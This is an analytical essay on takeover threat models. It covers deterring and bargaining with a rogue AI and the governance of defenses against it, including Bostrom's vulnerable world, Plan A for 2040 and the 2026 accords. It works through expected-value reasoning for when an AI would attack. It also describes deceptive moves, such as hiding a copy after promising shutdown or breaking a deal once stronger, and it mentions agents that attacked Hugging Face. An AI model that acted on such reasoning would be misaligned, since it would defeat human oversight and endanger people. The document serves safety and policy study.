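Whether an AI attacks depends as much on its goals as on its situation. An AI that mainly wants to work on mathematics might be almost as happy with a few servers as with the whole world, so S would be close to W and it would attack only if it were nearly certain to succeed. An AI that wants as many resources as it can get might value anything people could offer at a tiny fraction of what it could take, so almost any chance of success would be enough for it to attack.

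S also includes the option of attacking later. An AI that expects a 40% chance of success next year values waiting at up to 40, so it might hold off today even if an attack now had a 30% chance of success. People could easily mistake this delay for successful deterrence. They would be safer a year later only if they had used the time to reduce the AI's chances below the point at which it would attack.

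### Whether threats work on an AI

Three authors linked to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that anyone could deter a powerful rogue AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that deterrence needs an opponent who notices threats, weighs the costs and changes course to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI is unlikely to have the same incentives as a person or a government. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may lose their effect once the AI can copy itself and find its own compute and energy.

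Gruetzemacher is more hopeful. He argues that stronger infrastructure and believable containment plans would make a takeover harder to plan, so an AI might decide against it. An AI has little reason to fear a shutdown so destructive that no leader would order it. The stocks of food and medicine he recommends would reduce the harm from a shutdown, which would also make the threat of one more believable.

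These views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of deterrence. Punishment lowers F, and it works only if the AI has something to lose that people can reach. An AI with copies in 30 countries may lose very little when one copy goes offline. Denial lowers p, which matters to any AI that estimates its chances before acting. The Los Alamos argument is convincing about punishment but much weaker about denial.

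An AI could still misjudge its chances or act without considering them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could have passed their test without attacking anyone, so they were hardly calculating carefully. Threats are useless against such a system, but patched servers and spare power transformers still work, which is a good reason to prefer denial to punishment.

An attack can also partly fail, as Buterin points out, and this makes denial easier. For example, the AI might kill many people and destroy much of the economy while the survivors keep fighting. Suppose an AI gives itself a 40% chance of complete victory, worth 100, a 50% chance of partial failure, worth 10, and a 10% chance of total failure, worth 0. Attacking is then worth 45 on average. An AI that values its current position at 50 would not attack, even though the defenders have only a 10% chance of winning outright.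 An AI that values its position at 10 would attack, so the risk of partial failure gives little protection against an AI with almost nothing to lose.

Denial also deters an AI only if the AI knows about the defenses. Generous and colleagues, however, want more secrecy, because people currently train AI on public descriptions of the methods they would use to catch it. Generous and colleagues compare this to giving war plans to an enemy. Defenders could show that their protection is strong while hiding the details. For example, a government could announce that it has rehearsed shutting down every large data center without revealing how it would find the remaining copies of the AI.

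Threats can also backfire by making S smaller. If an AI believes that its developer will delete it at the first sign of disobedience, and it has already disobeyed once, it has a reason to attack before anyone notices. MAIM is meant to deter governments, but it could also encourage an AI to escape, because an AI that expects a foreign missile to hit its data center next week gains little by staying there.

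### Bargains with an AI

People could instead raise S by offering to let the AI keep running, give it some compute for a harmless goal, or reward it for revealing that its goals differ from theirs. MIRI suggests that research on deterring governments should combine threats with rewards, and the same reasoning applies here. If an attack has a 12% chance of success, W is 100 and F is 0, the attack is worth 12 to the AI on average, so the AI should prefer any certain offer worth more than that. People would gain too if they lost less by making the offer than they expect to lose from an attack.

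However, neither side can easily trust the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which shows whether someone is keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which penalizes breaking it. They discuss agreements between countries, but a bargain with an AI would also need both.

The AI has to worry that people will get what they want and then delete it. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep their word, an offer worth 20 is worth 10 to it, and attacking is better. It has to be more than 60% sure of them before accepting is the better choice. Laboratories often test models with invented situations, so it might also suspect that the offer is another test. And it can't enforce the deal in court, because an AI has no legal standing to do so.

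People could make their promise more believable by giving money or compute to an independent trust that must use it as agreed. They could also pay in small installments, so that the AI need not rely on one large promise. A developer that kept its word to earlier models would give later ones a reason to believe it. The AI would have the strongest assurance if it controlled something valuable, such as its own data center, but that would also improve its chances in an attack. Lukas Finnveden suggests that AIs could make an alliance work by each keeping some power. That arrangement is therefore much more dangerous when one of the parties is human.

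People would find it even harder to check that the AI keeps its side. A rogue AI might promise to shut down all its copies and hide one on a forgotten device. One copy might also refuse to honor what another had agreed to. An AI that keeps the bargain while it is weak may break it later. For example, if its chance of success grows from 12% to 40%, an offer worth 20 is no longer enough. People would have to keep limiting its compute and improving their own defenses as long as the agreement lasted.

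These problems are smaller before an AI escapes. A laboratory that still controls a model can check what it does, store its weights and reward it for admitting that it has other goals. Paying a rogue AI that has already taken a hospital's computers hostage would teach other systems that escaping is profitable. Rewarding AIs for coming forward is therefore more promising than paying ransom to those that have escaped.

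Rival governments could strengthen a bargain with an AI if one of them acted as a guarantor that the others couldn't easily pressure. But they could also ruin it, because an AI that knows how to build weapons would be valuable to any of them and could ask each government to improve on the previous one's offer.

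## Who would run the defense, and who would gain power from it

A government that could find and shut down a rogue AI anywhere in the world could do the same to a rival's AI. It would have to know where everyone's chips were and be able to disable them, which is much of what it would need to dominate everyone else. A successful defense might therefore leave one power in charge. Some people accept this risk because they think only central control can prevent a catastrophe, while others look for defenses that work without anyone in charge.

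### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mix of harm and benefit. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough, a single angry student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have eliminated a material as common as glass.

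Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and they have no dependable way to cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Among billions of people, a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

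Making such people rarer would help little, because nobody knows whether it would take one of them or a million to cause disaster with a black ball. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the six factors of ten between one and a million. Halving the number of destructive people spans only 0.3 of a factor of ten, so it lowers the risk by about 5%. Bostrom suggests 5–10%. By the same reasoning, closing half of the world's careless AI laboratories might achieve little if one is enough to cause a disaster.

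Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing within countries and a global authority that can bind states. Policing would matter most if small groups could build a dangerous AI, while a global authority would matter most if governments were racing each other. To show how far policing might go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers can send police or a drone when something looks suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

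Bostrom doesn't say whether governments should build the system. It could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government with a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he thinks waiting for a clear threat is also risky, because the system would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Governments could build it early and keep it on standby, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone worse might later activate it. Requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate would reduce that risk. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

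### Armor or police

Buterin thinks universal surveillance is unworkable without a hegemon, because each state would see another's attempt to watch everyone as a threat. A powerful AI could also take over a centrally run defense and use it to attack. If a rogue AI broke into the surveillance system, it would be able to locate every potential opponent. He therefore prefers to "armor the sheep". An air filter protects the people in a building without giving its owner power over anybody else, and an intruder would gain almost nothing by controlling it.

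Kokotajlo thinks defensive technology alone can't stop superintelligence, just as armor alone can't stop murder. In his view, the world might survive if some weaker AIs were misaligned, but the most powerful ones must be aligned at all times, and somebody has to enforce that. He wants governments to regulate the development of advanced AI together, through something that would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He believes attack generally beats defense in AI, but thinks joint regulation could work anyway. Noah Weinberger, a student of political science, objected in the same discussion that any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and that two of them, the United States and China, are the countries racing to build advanced AI.

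Buterin and Kokotajlo are closer than their slogans suggest. The hardware treaty that Buterin favors would need inspectors too. He worries most about military projects, and he expects militaries to demand exemptions for them. With those exemptions, the treaty would slow everyone except the people he considers most dangerous. Kokotajlo agrees that building one aligned hegemon isn't the only path. They disagree mainly about how much protection armor could provide if policing failed.

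### Whether to spread capability

Buterin wants AI capability to spread because defense becomes unrealistic when one actor is far ahead. If several groups have similar systems, one can find a flaw or design a vaccine that the others missed. He therefore considers hostility to open-weight models risky and supports giving the public and infrastructure operators their own AI tools. But he doesn't think openness justifies speeding up the most advanced research.

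The counterargument is that each new holder of a powerful system might lose control of it. Suppose there are n holders, each loses control with probability p, and the others fail to stop any given rogue with probability u. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one unstopped rogue is

1 − (1 − p · u)^n

If there is only one holder, nobody else can stop its system from doing harm, so u, the chance that a rogue system isn't stopped, is 1. The risk is then p, the chance that the holder's system goes rogue. Spreading the technology to n holders lowers the risk only if u is below about 1/n. Five holders would have to stop more than about 80% of rogue systems, and fifty would have to stop more than about 98%.

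This comparison assumes that p stays the same. Competition might make each holder more careless, and the others would then have to stop an even larger share. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the danger that a single holder keeps control of its AI and becomes a dictator.

People who favor spreading AI assume that the holders will stay close in capability and that defense is affordable, which would make u small. People who favor restricting it tend to assume that attack is so much easier than defense that a second or third powerful AI would make little difference. Sharing models can reduce the lead, but it can't speed up the delivery of physical defenses such as air filters. The case for spreading AI is therefore stronger for software, where a similar AI can find and repair the same flaws, than for biology, where one successful attack could kill millions.

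Anthropic argues for a large lead instead. It wants the United States and its allies to enforce export controls and stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It thinks this might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If capability doubles every four months, the leader would then be 8 to 64 times as capable as the follower. Anthropic also says such a lead would support its efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. The company has a commercial interest in keeping competitors behind.

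A lead of this size could help if the main danger came from a Chinese laboratory. But if an American system went rogue, the Chinese systems that might help stop it would be one or two years behind. The world would then depend on other American companies that had stayed close to the leader. Such companies could still exist under export controls, but not if the leading companies merged.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a single project that several governments sponsor and oversee, focusing on democracies including the United States. Shared oversight would make it harder for one president to misuse the AI, but it wouldn't provide an independent system to turn to if the project's own AI went rogue.

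### Reassuring the other powers

A country that built a powerful defensive AI might intend to use it only against rogue AIs, but it would have to convince its rivals of that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince others that it wouldn't use overwhelming power to threaten their survival. Promises and treaties are hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty for breaking them that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Elections also replace leaders, and having so much power may change what leaders want.

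Patell and Guest suggest putting assets in the hands of others. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They also suggest an "active shield", a weapon that works only for defense, for instance because it switches itself off when it enters another country's airspace. Rivals would need to verify that these limits were real, that nobody could trick the weapon, and that the country didn't also have a large stock of ordinary weapons. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative, and think restraint is more feasible if rivals are unsure whether overwhelming power is possible.

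Such limits suit missile defenses better than defenses against rogue AI. A weapon that can't cross a border can't remove copies of the rogue AI from foreign data centers, and one that waits for an attack might act too late. Placing chips abroad seems more promising because it gives other countries some control without weakening the defensive AI in normal times. But the host could shut the chips down by mistake, or under pressure from the rogue AI, when the defenders needed them most.

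### Who pays for protection

Many defenses help people who didn't pay for them. Suppose a program costs $1 billion and prevents $8 billion of expected damage, spread equally among ten powers. Each would gain $800 million, so none has a reason to pay for the program alone. With two equal powers, each would gain $4 billion, so either would have reason to pay for it alone. A more multipolar world may therefore have less money for shared defenses, such as repairs to widely used software or early warning of new diseases, even though it has more potential defenders.

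The disadvantages of caution, on the other hand, fall mostly on whoever is cautious. A company that delays a model for six months of tests may lose customers, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk. Bostrom guesses that a personal gain of less than 1% of income might be enough to persuade half the world's people to act in ways that would together devastate civilization.

Clear warnings don't always solve this problem. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. According to Bostrom, eliminating most of their weapons would also have saved them more than $10 trillion, yet they made only limited cuts. Yudkowsky pointed out in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that even Covid didn't lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. A defense that works also leaves little evidence that it was needed,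 which makes continued funding hard to justify.

Countries have the best reason to fund protection they can benefit from on their own, such as backup power. This is one attraction of a strategy from the research organization RAND. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race to advanced AI or restricting its pace. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could "ride out" a first strike had less reason to fire in a panic.

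The strategy could preserve a world with several powers, and the United States could begin without anyone's agreement. But it is mainly a plan for defending against other states. Resilient data centers would be harder to shut down if a rogue AI were running in them, and unless research slowed, the defenses might always be behind the latest AI system.

### How governments could lose the choice

Governments that don't want to restrain AI today might want to later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make later restraint impossible. Barnett works at MIRI, which has drafted an agreement for the United States and China to restrain AI. The agreement would limit large training runs and some research that might lead to superintelligence (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). *The Closing Window* assumes a similar arrangement, in which governments move large groups of AI chips into monitored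 data centers and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

The arrangement focuses on training because a finished model can run on a few chips, which are much harder to monitor than a large cluster. Barnett also considers deletion an unsolved problem. Even if a company erased a dangerous model, it couldn't prove to a foreign government that no copy remained, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

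He lists 15 developments that could undermine restraint and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. These are some examples:

| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI chips spread to places where nobody can find them | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms make large clusters unnecessary | Almost impossible |
| Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
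| Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| States refuse inspections | Yes |

Algorithms may be the most urgent item. Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the slower rate would bring that down to 1,000 chips in a little over four years, and the faster rate in just over one year. A treaty that allowed anyone to own 1,000 unmonitored chips would then no longer prevent them from training such a model.

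Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should prepare early. They could fit new chips with always-on location trackers, prevent chip factories from spreading to more countries, and require companies to report incidents and dangerous capabilities. None of this would stop AI development now. He also recommends selling small customers access to chips over the internet instead of the chips themselves.

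This last recommendation is a partial compromise with Buterin, since many people could use advanced AI while inspectors still knew where the chips were. But whoever owns the data center can cut off the others, so the recommendation spreads the use of AI more than control over it. Barnett conflicts directly with Buterin by listing a more multipolar world as one development that would make restraint harder, because the United States and China could no longer count on getting everyone else to follow.

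### The plan to wait until 2040

The most detailed attempt to combine restraint with a spread of power is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. The nonprofit calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but isn't one of its authors, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

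The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They also trace existing chips through sales records and search for data centers, and the authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of those chips. The chips go to licensed data centers that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander expects it would take only one or two years to develop. Neither government has to trust the other, because each can see what most of the other's chips are doing.

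Companies in both countries then train better models under a shared limit on capability, which the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people. Laboratories keep these AIs in data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. The AIs work on alignment until people are very sure of the results, perhaps around 2040. AI systems then get the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and humans still decide ordinary policy.

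The plan would spread power by having several companies in several countries advance together and giving the whole world access to their models. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. The governments would also restrict AI-driven economic growth to monitored zones. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, even if both countries had equal AI.

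Still, the United States and China would make the main decisions. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who almost have a vote and follow the rules in return for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. A country such as India or France would gain protection but would have little power to object if the United States and China changed the terms. If people wrongly concluded in 2040 that the AIs were aligned, they would have handed over the weapons they might need to correct the mistake.

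Some critics called tracking chips a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison. Inspecting factories and data centers is very different from putting a camera on every person. Tracking is feasible because few places can make advanced chips, as with plutonium. It would no longer be enough if better algorithms made ordinary computers sufficient for dangerous AI, so the plan also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress.

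Slowing algorithms while building more chips creates another danger. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress was on hold. If the agreement then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would have 10,000 times as much compute available. In the growth model with λ at 0.5, research would start 100 times as fast as with the chips of 2030. The extra chips would also make it harder for a hidden project to overtake everyone, because someone who had hidden 1.5% of the original stock would hold less than 0.001% of the world's compute by 2040. Building fewer chips would avoid the buildup of compute but make a hidden project more dangerous.

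The political objection may be harder to answer. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping a deal, but not make either side accept its terms. Alexander's account assumes that America makes only good decisions, so it doesn't test this problem.

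Others want a stricter plan. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued for penalties on sharing new AI research, because an efficient enough algorithm could make large data centers irrelevant. Another replied that both governments could secretly run such an algorithm if their inspectors learned of it. One of the plan's authors conceded that a much longer halt, which the scenario includes as an alternative, might be even better.

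### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The September 2026 agreements fall far short of these plans. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Every group in RAND's exercises had wanted such a channel. It would help establish that an attack was an accident, but talking after an incident is much easier to agree on than letting foreign inspectors into a data center.

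On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Outside auditors could give some of the early warning that Barnett wants if they told the government what they found. A company that fell behind its competitors could still abandon the accord.

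Some of the companies had already asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise limits how fast a company may develop AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

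The two governments could prepare for a stricter agreement before deciding whether they want one, by paying for the monitoring equipment and testing it on a few of their own data centers. If they wait until a crisis leads them to sign, each will spend the first year or two unable to check whether the other is complying.
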